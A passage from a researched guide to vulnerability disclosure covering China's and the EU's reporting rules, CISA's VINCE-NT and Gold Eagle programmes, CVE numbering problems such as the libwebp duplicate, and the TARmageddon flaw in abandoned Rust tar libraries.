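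Several accounts describe a much wider duty. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government, and Lawfare's introduction to a podcast on the subject says researchers must do so within 48 hours. The wording of Article 6 counts against both claims. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, extends the two-day duty to network operators, which might well include a cloud company such as Alibaba's. The guide also shows that lawyers still treat the two-day limit as current.

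The disagreement matters less to an individual user than it seems, because if the document viewer's vendor is a Chinese company, it must forward the user's report to the ministry within two days, even if the user had no duty to report to the ministry. An assistant should mention this before the user sends the file.

The rules also limit what people who find a flaw may do with it. According to The Record, Article 4 makes it illegal to collect, sell or publish information about vulnerabilities. Other provisions set conditions for publishing, so the ban cannot be complete. Under one of these conditions, as B2B Cyber Security describes it, researchers may not publish before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. Finders in China also may not give information to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's manufacturer. Chen's report to Apache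 fell within that exception, but a report to CERT/CC probably would not, since CERT/CC is a foreign organisation that does not make the product. An assistant that routinely suggests CERT/CC could therefore get a user in China into legal trouble. It should tell such a user about the restriction and suggest a local lawyer.

### Whether the reports reach state hackers

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has argued that China's rules turn vulnerability reports into weapons. According to B2B Cyber Security's summary of the argument, the Chinese state controls several hacker groups, which could immediately use the flaws that the ministry receives within 48 hours. The think tank's experts also suppose that the ministry's database is the source of the steady supply of previously unknown flaws used in Chinese attacks. Two of the experts, Dakota Cary and Kristin del Rosso, discussed the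 research on Lawfare's podcast, which introduced the rules as effectively supporting a government stockpile.

The first part of this argument is strong, because a government that employs hackers and learns of flaws before a fix exists has both the means and a motive to use those flaws. The second part is an inference. Proving it would require tracing a particular flaw from a company's report to the ministry and then to an attack, which is very hard to do from outside because the attackers might have found the flaw themselves. Log4Shell doesn't help prove it, since the ministry complained that it had not received the report.

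But a reporter has reason to be cautious even without that proof, because under the two-day limit the ministry learns of most flaws well before anyone can fix them. The libexpat repair took about ten months, and even curl's hurried fix took about four weeks.

### Europe's coordinators

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, instead requires each member state to name one of its CSIRTs as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator acts as a trusted intermediary between the person who finds a flaw and the vendor. It identifies and contacts the companies concerned, assists the finder, and negotiates publication dates, including for flaws that affect several companies. CERT/CC offers much the same service, but NIS2 requires every member state to provide it.

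Anyone can report to the coordinator, and member states must allow people to do so anonymously if they ask. The coordinator must protect the reporter's identity and make sure someone follows up on the report. This could help the person who saw another customer's invoice. If they worry about the company's lawyers, the coordinator can pass on the warning without naming them. Reporting anonymously does not make what they did lawful, though, and the company's server logs may still identify them.

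If the vendor cannot reproduce the viewer crash, it will have questions, and the user cannot answer them after reporting anonymously with no way to reply. A new email address without the user's name would solve most of this problem.

### What manufacturers must report under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report to the authorities any actively exploited vulnerability and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) notes that the reporting duty covers products already on the market and that national market surveillance authorities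 enforce it. The Act covers the document viewer if its vendor sells it in the EU.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) states that a newly found flaw without such evidence does not trigger the duty, however dangerous it is. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it lets malicious code into the product or its users' systems. One example is an attacker taking over the channel a vendor uses to send updates.

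The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer is aware once it is reasonably certain, and it may first make an initial assessment if it does so as soon as possible. A customer's report can start this process. Suppose another customer sends the viewer's vendor evidence that criminals used the same flaw to install malware, and the vendor is reasonably certain of this by ten o'clock on Monday 7 December 2026.

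| Date | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 December, 10:00 | Send an early warning, which lists at least the member states where it knows the viewer is available |
| Thursday 10 December, 10:00 | Send a fuller notification with general information about the viewer, an initial assessment, any measures it has taken, and any steps users can take |
| 21 December | (The vendor releases a fix) |
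| 4 January 2027 | Send the final report, at most 14 days after the fix |

After a severe incident, the manufacturer must send its final report within one month of its 72-hour notification. For an exploited vulnerability, the deadline for the final report starts only when the manufacturer has a fix or another measure that reduces the risk, so the reporting rules set no deadline for the fix itself.

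The law requires the manufacturer to report, while a private person who finds a flaw may choose whether to report it. But the user can affect when the manufacturer's reporting deadline starts to run. If the customer's file came from a stranger, or if the computer behaved oddly after the crash, the user's report should say so and give the times, because either could be the first sign of exploitation. The assistant should not call the flaw "actively exploited" based on one crash.

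### ENISA's reporting platform

The EU Agency for Cybersecurity, ENISA, opened the Single Reporting Platform for these notifications on the day the duty began. The manufacturer files one notification and chooses which coordinator receives it, normally the one in the member state where the company makes most of its product security decisions. According to Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026), this is likely to be an engineering site more often than a corporate headquarters, and the authorities have not published a list of factors for deciding. A company that picks the wrong country may have to file again.

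The coordinator forwards the notification to the CSIRTs of the other member states where the product is available. ENISA receives a copy at the same time, but gets only part of the information at first if the manufacturer claims one of the law's exceptional circumstances. Each extra recipient could leak the details, as could the vendors in the MadeYouReset case, although here at least one attacker already knows the flaw.

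According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the first version of the platform works only in English, and companies have to type each notification into a web form because their software cannot submit one automatically. More importantly for the viewer's user, the platform does not yet take voluntary reports. The law provides for them, and ENISA plans to add them in a later phase. Until then, an individual in the EU should write to the national coordinator directly.

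Help Net Security and the law firms described the platform in its opening days. Their accounts cover how it should work, but not whether companies have met the deadlines or whether the CSIRTs have kept the notifications secret. An assistant should not assure a user that a notification has helped anyone.

The table compares the new European duty with China's.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
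| Who must report | Companies that provide network products; by one account, network operators too | Manufacturers of products with digital elements |
| Which flaws | Vulnerabilities in their products, whether or not anyone has exploited them | Only those that attackers are exploiting |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| Recipient | The industry ministry | The chosen coordinator and ENISA, then other national CSIRTs |
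| Individual finders | The rules encourage them to report, and limit whom they may tell abroad | No duty to report |

The difference in which flaws must be reported matters more than Europe's shorter first deadline. Under the European duty, a CSIRT mostly learns about flaws that an attacker has already used. China's ministry also receives flaws that nobody has used yet, which are far more useful to a spy.

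The Cyber Resilience Act would not have required a notification when Chen reported Log4Shell to Apache in November, because the report gave no evidence of attacks. Once attackers were using the flaw in December, every manufacturer that knew of such attacks on its own product would have had 24 hours to send a warning. Apache would have had longer to prepare, because the duty does not apply to organisations that look after open-source software ("stewards", in the law's terms) until 11 December 2027.

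### CISA and Gold Eagle in the United States

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, coordinates the disclosure of flaws that put critical infrastructure at risk. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers technologies including industrial equipment, medical devices, connected household devices, open-source software and ordinary IT systems. A flaw in a document viewer that hospitals use would fit the program better than a flaw in one that a few small offices have installed. If a vendor does not respond, or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor. CERT/CC also uses a 45-day limit, but applies it to cooperative vendors as well.

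CISA used to take reports through CERT/CC's website, VINCE. On 17 September 2026 it opened a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) describes clearer forms, built-in tools for sharing files securely, and new terms, with "supplier" replacing "vendor" and "component" replacing "product". CISA planned to move active cases to VINCE-NT over the following weeks. Inactive cases stay on the old site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026).

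The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) and CISA now take reports through separate forms. According to the notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, all reports meant for CISA must go through VINCE-NT since 17 November, while the old VINCE site can still be used to reach CERT/CC. A model whose information about VINCE dates from before September may send the user to a form that CISA no longer reads, so the assistant should open CISA's current page first. The old VINCE accepted anonymous reports and let users take part in a case under an invented name. Anyone who needs the same on VINCE-NT should check its terms before submitting.

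Gold Eagle, a newer and more ambitious programme, is a clearinghouse for the growing number of flaws that AI models find. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set it up, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July. It is meant to stop people from scanning the same software twice, confirm which flaws are real, and get the most important fixes out first. The Treasury Department houses the programme, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Participation is voluntary (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

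At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone would be able to submit flaws to Gold Eagle through VINCE, and the law firm Steptoe (2026) confirmed that they could do so anonymously. Steptoe also wrote that VINCE shows reported vulnerabilities to the public, but this can only apply to finished notices, because participants discuss open cases in private.

In August, CISA described a slightly different sequence. Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). These descriptions are older than VINCE-NT. CISA's current form is the sensible route today, and Gold Eagle may not handle the report.

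The programme's achievements so far are hard to judge. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Critics in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* wanted the programme to check findings independently, set minimum standards of evidence and detect duplicates. CISA's August description covers at least two of these. curl's experience with Anthropic's scanner suggests that checking findings is the difficult part.

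Companies have a further reason to hesitate, because the programme's information sharing relies on legal protections that Congress had extended only to 30 September 2026. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes a senior official as saying that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said that companies might not want to tell the government about a flaw they had not yet fixed. A company's lawyers should check whether the protections are still in force. This is less of a concern for the viewer's user, who is reporting a flaw in someone else's product.

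### Finding the national team

A user in the EU can start from ENISA's list of coordinators. A user elsewhere can search for the country's name with "national CSIRT" or "national CERT", then check that the result is on a government website or linked from one. Many teams have one form for incidents, such as an infected computer, and another for vulnerabilities, which is the one the viewer's user needs.

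Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a reporting service for finders who cannot reach the owner of a flawed online service. It mainly covers government services, so it is a poor fit for a flaw in a commercial document viewer. In Japan, the Information-technology Promotion Agency receives reports from the public, and a separate body, JPCERT/CC, contacts the developers. The British centre and JPCERT/CC helped to write CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which urges companies to publish a disclosure policy but gives finders no new rights.

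If the user and the vendor are in different countries, the response team in the user's country is usually easier to write to, because it works in the user's language and can contact its counterpart abroad. The user can send the team the same short report they sent the vendor, along with the dates they wrote to the vendor and any replies.

### Could a government keep the flaw for itself?

Governments other than China's also keep flaws secret. By most accounts, the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and built an exploit for it, EternalBlue. Hackers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many computers did not have it. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

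The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the flaws it knows about or keep them secret. Several agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger to the public. CISA takes part, but states that flaws reported to it for coordinated disclosure are not subject to the process, so the agencies should never get to vote on keeping the viewer's flaw secret. This is a real protection because CISA has also publicly committed to coordinating a fix and then publishing. It still depends on trust, since an outsider cannot check who reads a report or what they do with it before publication.

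Gold Eagle makes the position less clear. Steptoe lists the NSA director among the clearinghouse's members. A report that becomes one of CISA's disclosure cases falls under the exemption. But the clearinghouse also coordinates scanning for flaws, and CISA's statement does not obviously cover flaws that a federal agency finds this way, because they did not come from an outside reporter. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf told TechTarget that a large central store of unfixed flaws would attract other countries' hackers. When the programme launched, its administrators were still building a system to share flaws without leaking them.

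But a government team can do things that the user cannot. It can get an answer from a company that ignores strangers, and it can warn hospitals and power companies before the flaw becomes public. In the EU, it must also protect an anonymous reporter's identity. If the vendor already knows about the flaw and millions of people use the software, these benefits will often outweigh the risk. A secret flaw is most useful to a spy while the vendor is unaware of it, and it loses most of its value once users install the fix.

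The user should therefore write to the vendor, as Chen wrote to Apache, before or on the same day as they write to the government team. They can also ask the team who else will see the report, whether that includes an intelligence agency, and when the team expects to publish. If the vendor is already working on a fix and answering messages, the user may not need to involve a government. If the user can't find anyone at the vendor, the decision is harder because the government might be the only other party that knows about the flaw. A user outside China can then report to CERT/CC as well, so that no single agency decides what happens to the flaw.

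## Getting a CVE identifier: the libwebp flaw

A flaw should have only one CVE identifier, but in September 2023 Google published two for the same flaw in libwebp, a library that browsers and many other programs use to read WebP images. In the first, Google described the flaw as a Chrome bug, which was of little help to people using other software that contained libwebp, such as a document viewer.

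### One flaw under two numbers

A WebP file can save space by using short codes for common values and longer codes for rare ones. To read these codes, libwebp builds lookup tables, and it set aside memory for them based on a fixed list of sizes. Those sizes covered the first table, which handles up to 8 bits of a code, but not the further tables that longer codes need. Since the library accepts codes of up to 15 bits, a specially made image could cause it to write past the end of that memory. This explanation comes from the second identifier's record, which Bonaccorso (2023) quotes in *Re: CVE-2023-4863*. The record credits Apple's security engineers and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, with finding the flaw.

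The first CVE record, CVE-2023-4863, listed Chrome as the affected product, so someone checking their own software could reasonably have updated Chrome and stopped there. Many scanning programs compare installed software with the products listed in CVE records, so they could have found an old copy of Chrome but missed an old copy of libwebp inside a document viewer.

Specialists identified the library quickly. Red Hat's bug tracker entry, *CVE-2023-4863 libwebp* (2023), dates from 11 September, and people were discussing the library on oss-security by 21 September. But a small company that relied on the product name could have lost two weeks, until Google published CVE-2023-5129 on 25 September. That record named libwebp and gave the affected versions, from 0.5.0 up to but not including 1.3.2.

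In a mailing list thread archived by Openwall (2023), Solar Designer wrote that the description for the second CVE number looked like the one the first should have had. Salvatore Bonaccorso, a Debian developer, asked for clarification from the organisations that had assigned the two numbers. By 28 September, Google had rejected the second number as a duplicate.

The current rules support that decision. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid a CNA from giving several identifiers to products that share the same vulnerable code. A CNA that merges two identifiers should consider which one came first and which one people already use. Both favoured the identifier with the worse description. Rejecting the duplicate did not by itself correct the first record, which is why the rules also call for CNAs to update a record that is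 materially wrong.

The rejected number also remained in use. Rapid7's *Rocky Linux* (2023), a page in the security company's vulnerability database, shows that the company added CVE-2023-5129 in March 2024, more than five months after its rejection. The page's advice to update libwebp is still sound, even though the number is invalid. Alpine Linux's *CVE-2023-5129* still lists the library's version range. A user who finds this number in a scan report should look up CVE-2023-4863 instead.

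The user can check the document viewer by searching its vendor's advisories for CVE-2023-4863. Under the CVE Program's rules, updating a faulty library does not create a new vulnerability in the viewer, so the vendor's advisory should cite the library's CVE number. If there is no advisory, the user can ask the vendor which version of libwebp the viewer contains. An assistant should open the current CVE record, and should not conclude that the viewer is safe just because a record names only Chrome.

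### Finding the right CNA

In September 2025, CISA (2025) counted more than 460 CNAs. The CVE Program's list of partners gives each CNA's scope, such as "Supplier X's products only". Organisations called Roots recruit and supervise the CNAs, and Top-Level Roots supervise the Roots. A CNA of last resort assigns identifiers when no other CNA's scope fits.

The user first needs to know which supplier's code is at fault, which usually means waiting for the vendor to investigate. They then find that supplier in the list of partners, read its scope and use the contact listed there. If the fault is in a library and the library's supplier is a CNA, the viewer's vendor must notify that supplier and let it assign the identifier first.

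The CNA should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in its scope and somebody has published the flaw or expects to. It must then give the identifier to the person who reported the flaw. A user who has already asked another CNA should mention this, because two requests can produce two identifiers for the same flaw. Since August, a CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would obstruct its publication. If the only channel it offers is a bounty programme with such terms, it loses its right to assign first, and the user may ask another CNA.

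If no CNA covers the product, the last resort is usually MITRE, a non-profit that runs the CVE Program under a contract with CISA. MITRE prefers the supplier to make the request, but accepts one from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached. The requester must state on the form what is affected and what kind of flaw it is, and must believe in good faith that the flaw is real and has no identifier yet.

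A user who has only seen the viewer crash may not be able to say that honestly. They should report the crash and wait for someone to confirm it. A user in China should also consider the country's restrictions on disclosing vulnerabilities to foreign organisations before writing to MITRE.

### Three requests

Passbolt, which makes a password manager, announced on 3 December 2026 that it had become a CNA. A user who finds a flaw in its software still reports it directly to the company, which can now assign the CVE identifier while it prepares the fix, so the user doesn't need to fill in a second form. In the report, they can ask whether Passbolt intends to assign an identifier and how it will credit them.

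Suppose the faulty library belongs to two volunteers who keep their code on GitHub and have no CNA of their own. The user reports the flaw through the repository's private form. If the volunteers confirm it, they can request an identifier in the draft advisory, because GitHub is a CNA, as InventiveHQ notes. The user cannot make this request for them.

However, the location of the code doesn't determine who assigns the identifier. Some open-source projects have their own CNA, including the Linux kernel, whose CVE team assigns its identifiers. Depending on another organisation can also cause delays. LorinaB (2026) explains in *XWiki et CryptPad* that the French open-source company XWiki requested identifiers from an outside CNA until it became one itself on 2 December, and that the wait could make it harder to publish the fix and the advisory together.

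**A project with neither.** The invented library libpage has its own website, and no CNA covers it. The user sends the maintainers the short report about a page width of -1. The maintainers confirm the flaw, fix it and ask MITRE for a number. If they would rather not deal with the form, the user could send a request like this one:

```
Product: libpage, from the project's own website
Affected: 3.2.1. Not affected: 3.1.0. Fixed: 3.2.2
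Type: mishandles a negative page width
Effect: crash. The maintainers found no way to do more.
Supplier: confirmed the flaw on 3 December. It is not a CNA.
Earlier requests for an identifier: none
Public source: release notes for 3.2.2, due on 10 December
```

The last line matters because MITRE doesn't publish a record until someone has described the flaw publicly elsewhere, and the maintainers' release notes are the natural place to do that. MITRE doesn't coordinate the disclosure either, so the user and the maintainers have to agree on the date themselves.

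When an assistant writes a practice request or a sample advisory, it should use a number beginning with CVE-1900, which the CVE Program sets aside for examples. A made-up number with a real year could belong to a different, real flaw.

### What a record's status means

| Status | Meaning | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | A CNA has set the number aside but has not published a record | Ask the vendor, and do not guess what the number covers |
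| Published | The record describes the flaw, names at least one product that is or may be affected, and links to another public source | Compare the versions and read the vendor's advisory |
| Disputed | Someone disagrees with a published record, which must explain why | Read both sides |
| Rejected | The CNA has withdrawn the number or never used it | Read the reason. If it is a duplicate, look up the other number |

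"Disputed" is a tag on a published record, so a disputed record keeps its details, while a rejected one may lose them. For example, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-5129* (2023) now has a sentence about the duplicate instead of a technical description.

A user may see a CVE number in a vendor's release notes and find no record for it. This is normal for a short time. A CNA that makes one of its own numbers public should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. Reserved numbers can also leak early, as they did in the PHP2Shell case.

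### When a vendor refuses

If a vendor says that the crash is not a vulnerability, the user should first ask why, because the vendor may have a good reason. The CVE Program tells CNAs not to count behaviour that has no effect on security, and an attack that works only by sending overwhelming traffic normally doesn't qualify either. But a loss of availability can count, so "it is only a crash" is not a sufficient reason if a stranger's file can cause it. If a CNA cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a CVE identifier.

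If the two sides still disagree, the user can open a formal dispute, which may go up to the CNA's Root. Since August, users have been able to ask the CNA of last resort for a number without opening a dispute if the vendor accepts that the flaw is real but does not want to give it one. MITRE says such refusals are common among companies that assign numbers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. MITRE puts requests for these numbers in the same queue as all the others.

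A faster procedure applies to flaws that are already public. If the vendor's CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A user should not publish a flaw just to use this procedure, because the harm of giving attackers the details would outweigh the benefit of getting a number.

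Often the user can accept the refusal. hyper's maintainer decided against an identifier for MadeYouReset but still released a patch. The exception is a flaw that other people must act on. Doyle reports in *CISA Adds WordPress Core Flaw CVE-2026-119977 to KEV Catalog* that WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, released version 7.1.4 in late October 2026 without a CVE identifier for a flaw it fixed. CISA later listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. Administrators who choose updates by CVE number would have had no number to look for when the fix came out.

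### Why the number comes after the report

An identifier does not prove that a flaw exists. CNAs have to use judgment and should assign an identifier in doubtful cases, and they sometimes reject one after finding that there was no vulnerability. An identifier also does not mean that anyone is working on a fix, because CNAs should assign one whether or not a fix exists. *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026), by the Austrian law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, advises treating the identifier, the publication of details and the security update as separate steps.

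A user who requests a CVE identifier from MITRE before telling the vendor has therefore started only the least urgent step. This may also lead to a dispute, since MITRE finds that vendors dispute records more often after publication than before, sometimes because of communication problems. If the user tells the vendor first, the vendor can confirm which versions are affected, prepare a fix and often request the identifier too.

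Finders have legitimate reasons to want a CVE identifier. It lets them refer to their work and helps administrators find the right update. Both can wait until the vendor has confirmed the flaw.

### More records than analysts can handle

CNAs published 48,171 CVE records in 2025. In early 2026, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135 for the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). SC Media (2026) reported that the total had passed 67,000 by 18 September and that CVEForecast.org projected about 96,000 by the end of December. The total had already passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026).

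If the September and November counts used the same method, CNAs published about 260 records a day until mid-September and about 540 a day over the next two months. SC Media attributes the increase partly to AI models that can find vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Many of these flaws may have existed for years, so the increase in records does not mean that software has become more dangerous at the same rate.

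The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies every record into its National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts used to try to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each one. Scanners and security teams rely on these details. The analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew.

On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse everything. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists the three groups that now have priority:

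- flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to use
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup programs, and in some of the libraries they need

NIST labels the rest "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, which it will schedule as resources allow. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the CNA has supplied one.

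A flaw like libwebp's would probably still qualify, because browsers depend on the library. A flaw in the document viewer would qualify only if attackers were exploiting it or the federal government used the viewer. Otherwise people will have to rely on what the CNA wrote, and a mistake in the list of products may go uncorrected for longer. MITRE also tends to cover as many flaws as possible rather than add scores and classifications to each. The record for libpage might therefore contain little more than what the maintainers and the user provided.

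CISA responded in September with a framework for the quality of CVE records. According to SC Media, it covers the programme's governance, the organisations taking part, the computer systems and the content of the records. Proposed measures include the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often CNAs correct records after publication. The correction rate will be hard to interpret. A high rate could mean that the first versions were careless, or that CNAs were conscientious about making the kind of quick correction people needed in the libwebp case.

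### AI companies as CNAs

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which AI companies whose models find many of these flaws can assign CVE identifiers to the ones they discover. The companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person check each finding, and look for duplicates. They may not assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA.

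If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company must tell the supplier that it can choose one. The company may assign a CVE number and publish the record itself after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. This is very little time for the two volunteers on GitHub, who may not read their messages every day. The trial requires companies to limit avoidable exposure before a fix, so they should not treat 72 hours as a deadline for publishing a secret flaw. The trial's text would be safer if it said this outright.

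The CVE Program's board was still discussing duplicate findings and credit in August, according to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). The trial does not let a chatbot assign identifiers, so an assistant from one of these companies should still send the user to the supplier.

### Who pays for the programme, and who controls it

The US government has been the CVE Program's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. Relying on one funder nearly stopped the programme in April 2025, when CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE was about to expire. The Record reported that CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute.

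The next deadline, in March 2026, passed quietly. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites January minutes in which the board heard there would be no "funding cliff". According to the article's sources, the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. But MITRE has refused to show the new contract even to a board member who repeatedly asked for it. The board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions. Outsiders therefore have to take the funding assurances largely on trust.

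During the crisis, board members and others set up the CVE Foundation to explore how to run the programme without depending on one government. One of its founders, Pete Allor, told CSO Online that the better funding had made the group reconsider its next steps. CISA is willing to consider more varied sources of money but opposes private funding, which it says would make the programme less of a public good. The Institute for Security and Technology wants other countries to help pay for and run a global catalogue with more open governance.

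Europe has gained more control within the existing system. On 3 December 2026, ENISA became the third Top-Level Root, alongside CISA and MITRE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. It can now recruit and supervise CNAs, help settle disputes, and assign CVE numbers as a last resort for flaws reported to it or to the EU's network of national response teams. European CNAs can choose whether to move under ENISA. A user in the EU who reports the libwebp flaw to a national team may therefore be able to get a number without going to MITRE.

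ENISA has also developed its own system for identifying vulnerabilities, and the EU runs a vulnerability database, but the database is built on CVE identifiers. CSO Online reported talks about amending the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. The amendment would protect Europe if American funding failed again, but it could also give one flaw two official numbers, as happened with libwebp, unless each record clearly linked to the other.

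## A shared library with no active owner: TARmageddon

Google maintained libwebp, so it could release a fixed version for everyone else to adopt. Many shared libraries have nobody to do that. In August 2025 the security company Edera found a flaw in tokio-tar, a library for the programming language Rust that reads and writes tar archives (single files that bundle many others). Programmers had downloaded tokio-tar more than 5 million times, but nobody was actively maintaining it. Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* describes how the company tried to get the flaw fixed in several copies of the code with different owners.

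The viewer's user could face the same problem if the vendor replies that the crash comes from a bundled library whose last release was five years ago.

### Two sizes for one file

A tar archive is one long stream of data. Each file in it starts with a header that gives the file's name and size, and a program uses the size to skip to the next header. A newer kind of header, PAX, can override the older kind, ustar. If the two give different sizes, a program should use the PAX size.

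tokio-tar used the ustar size to decide how far to skip. If the PAX header says that a file is 1 MB long and the ustar header says zero, tokio-tar skips nothing and reads the start of the file's contents as the next header. If those contents are themselves a tar archive, it unpacks the hidden files as if they belonged to the outer archive. A security scanner that reads the sizes correctly sees only one file there.

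An attacker could use this against uv, Astral's tool for installing Python packages. The attacker uploads a package with a legitimate configuration file and hides a second file with the same name in an inner archive. During installation, the second file overwrites the first and can then run the attacker's code. Edera rated the severity 8.1 out of 10. Rust prevents many memory errors, but it does not catch logic errors like this one.

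### Four copies of the code

A fork is a copy of a project that other people develop separately. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2025-0110* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, traces all the affected libraries to async-tar, itself a fork of an older library, tar-rs.

| Library | Origin | Replied to Edera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| async-tar | Fork of tar-rs | 2 September | Its maintainer wrote a patch |
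| tokio-tar | Fork of async-tar, and the most downloaded | 22 August | No fix |
| krata-tokio-tar | Fork of tokio-tar | Edera's own library | Edera patched it, then retired it |
| astral-tokio-tar | Fork of krata-tokio-tar, maintained by Astral | 22 August | Fixed in version 0.5.6 |

Edera found the flaw on 21 August and had a small reproducer the same day. On 22 August it wrote to the maintainers, the Rust Foundation and several downstream projects, and set a publication date of 21 October, 60 days later. Neither async-tar nor tokio-tar had a SECURITY.md file or a public contact, so Edera had to track down the right people through what it calls "social engineering and community sleuthing". Social engineering usually means tricking people, which a user doesn't need to do, because they can ask other developers whom to write to.

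Edera's timeline shows that someone at tokio-tar, which Edera calls abandoned, replied within a day and received the patch. No fixed release had followed by October. That person may have had no time, or may have been able to change the code but had no permission to publish a new version. The user should therefore ask in the first exchange both whether the person can review a fix and whether they can release one.

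Among the downstream projects, Binstalk planned to switch to Astral's fork or stop using the library altogether. Opa-wasm was safe because it never used the faulty function. The others did not reply.

The public CVE record then omitted tokio-tar, the library whose users most needed a warning. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62518* (2025) lists only Astral's fork as affected, in versions before 0.5.6, although heise online's *Vulnerability discovered in Rust library for tar archives* notes that the flaw affects the whole family of libraries. Someone who searched the record for tokio-tar could have missed the problem, much as users of libwebp did. A separate advisory in GitLab's database does cover tokio-tar. Debian's *CVE-2025-62518* shows a fix in the distribution's newer branches, but the trixie release still has a vulnerable version because Debian considers the issue minor.

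### Finding forks and their owners

An archived repository or several unanswered reports of serious bugs suggest that a library is abandoned. A long gap between releases is weaker evidence, because a small, finished library may need no changes for years.

GitHub lists a project's forks, but most are idle copies made to propose a single change. The user should look for forks with recent commits of their own and search the package registry, where programmers download libraries. A fork that other people rely on often has its own name there, as astral-tokio-tar does. An assistant can sort through dozens of forks quickly and, if it can run programs, run the reproducer on each in a sandbox. It should test the ancestors too. Edera found that Rust's standard tar library handled the malformed archive correctly, so it could recommend that library as a temporary replacement.

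The version history usually shows who made the latest changes, often with an email address. The registry shows who owns the package. The owners matter more because only they can publish a new version under the existing name, and people who install the library from the registry do not get a fix that exists only in the repository. The user can write to both groups, leaving the details of the vulnerability out of the first message.

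Edera also told the Rust Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, but does not report what the Foundation did. A language's security team usually cannot repair other people's packages, but it may know how to reach an owner. It can also explain how to get a warning into the language's advisory database, which automated tools check when programmers build their software.

Edera does not mention a coordinator such as CERT/CC. It had engineers who could write patches within a day, and it maintained one of the forks itself. Someone with only a crashing file should ask a coordinator for help sooner, especially if several vendors bundle the library.

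### Whom to tell first

The first people to contact are the maintainers of active forks, since they can produce a fix that others can adopt. The next are the maintainers of dependents, the programs and libraries that use the flawed code. Many registries list dependents, and Edera used download counts to choose which ones to contact. This is a practical way to start, but automated builds may inflate the counts by downloading the same package many times a day, and registries don't show which companies use the code in private software. A dependent may also be safe, as Opa-wasm was.

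The table shows some invented dependents of an invented library, libink, which reads fonts inside documents.

| Dependent | Downloads a month | Whose files does it open? | Answers security reports? |
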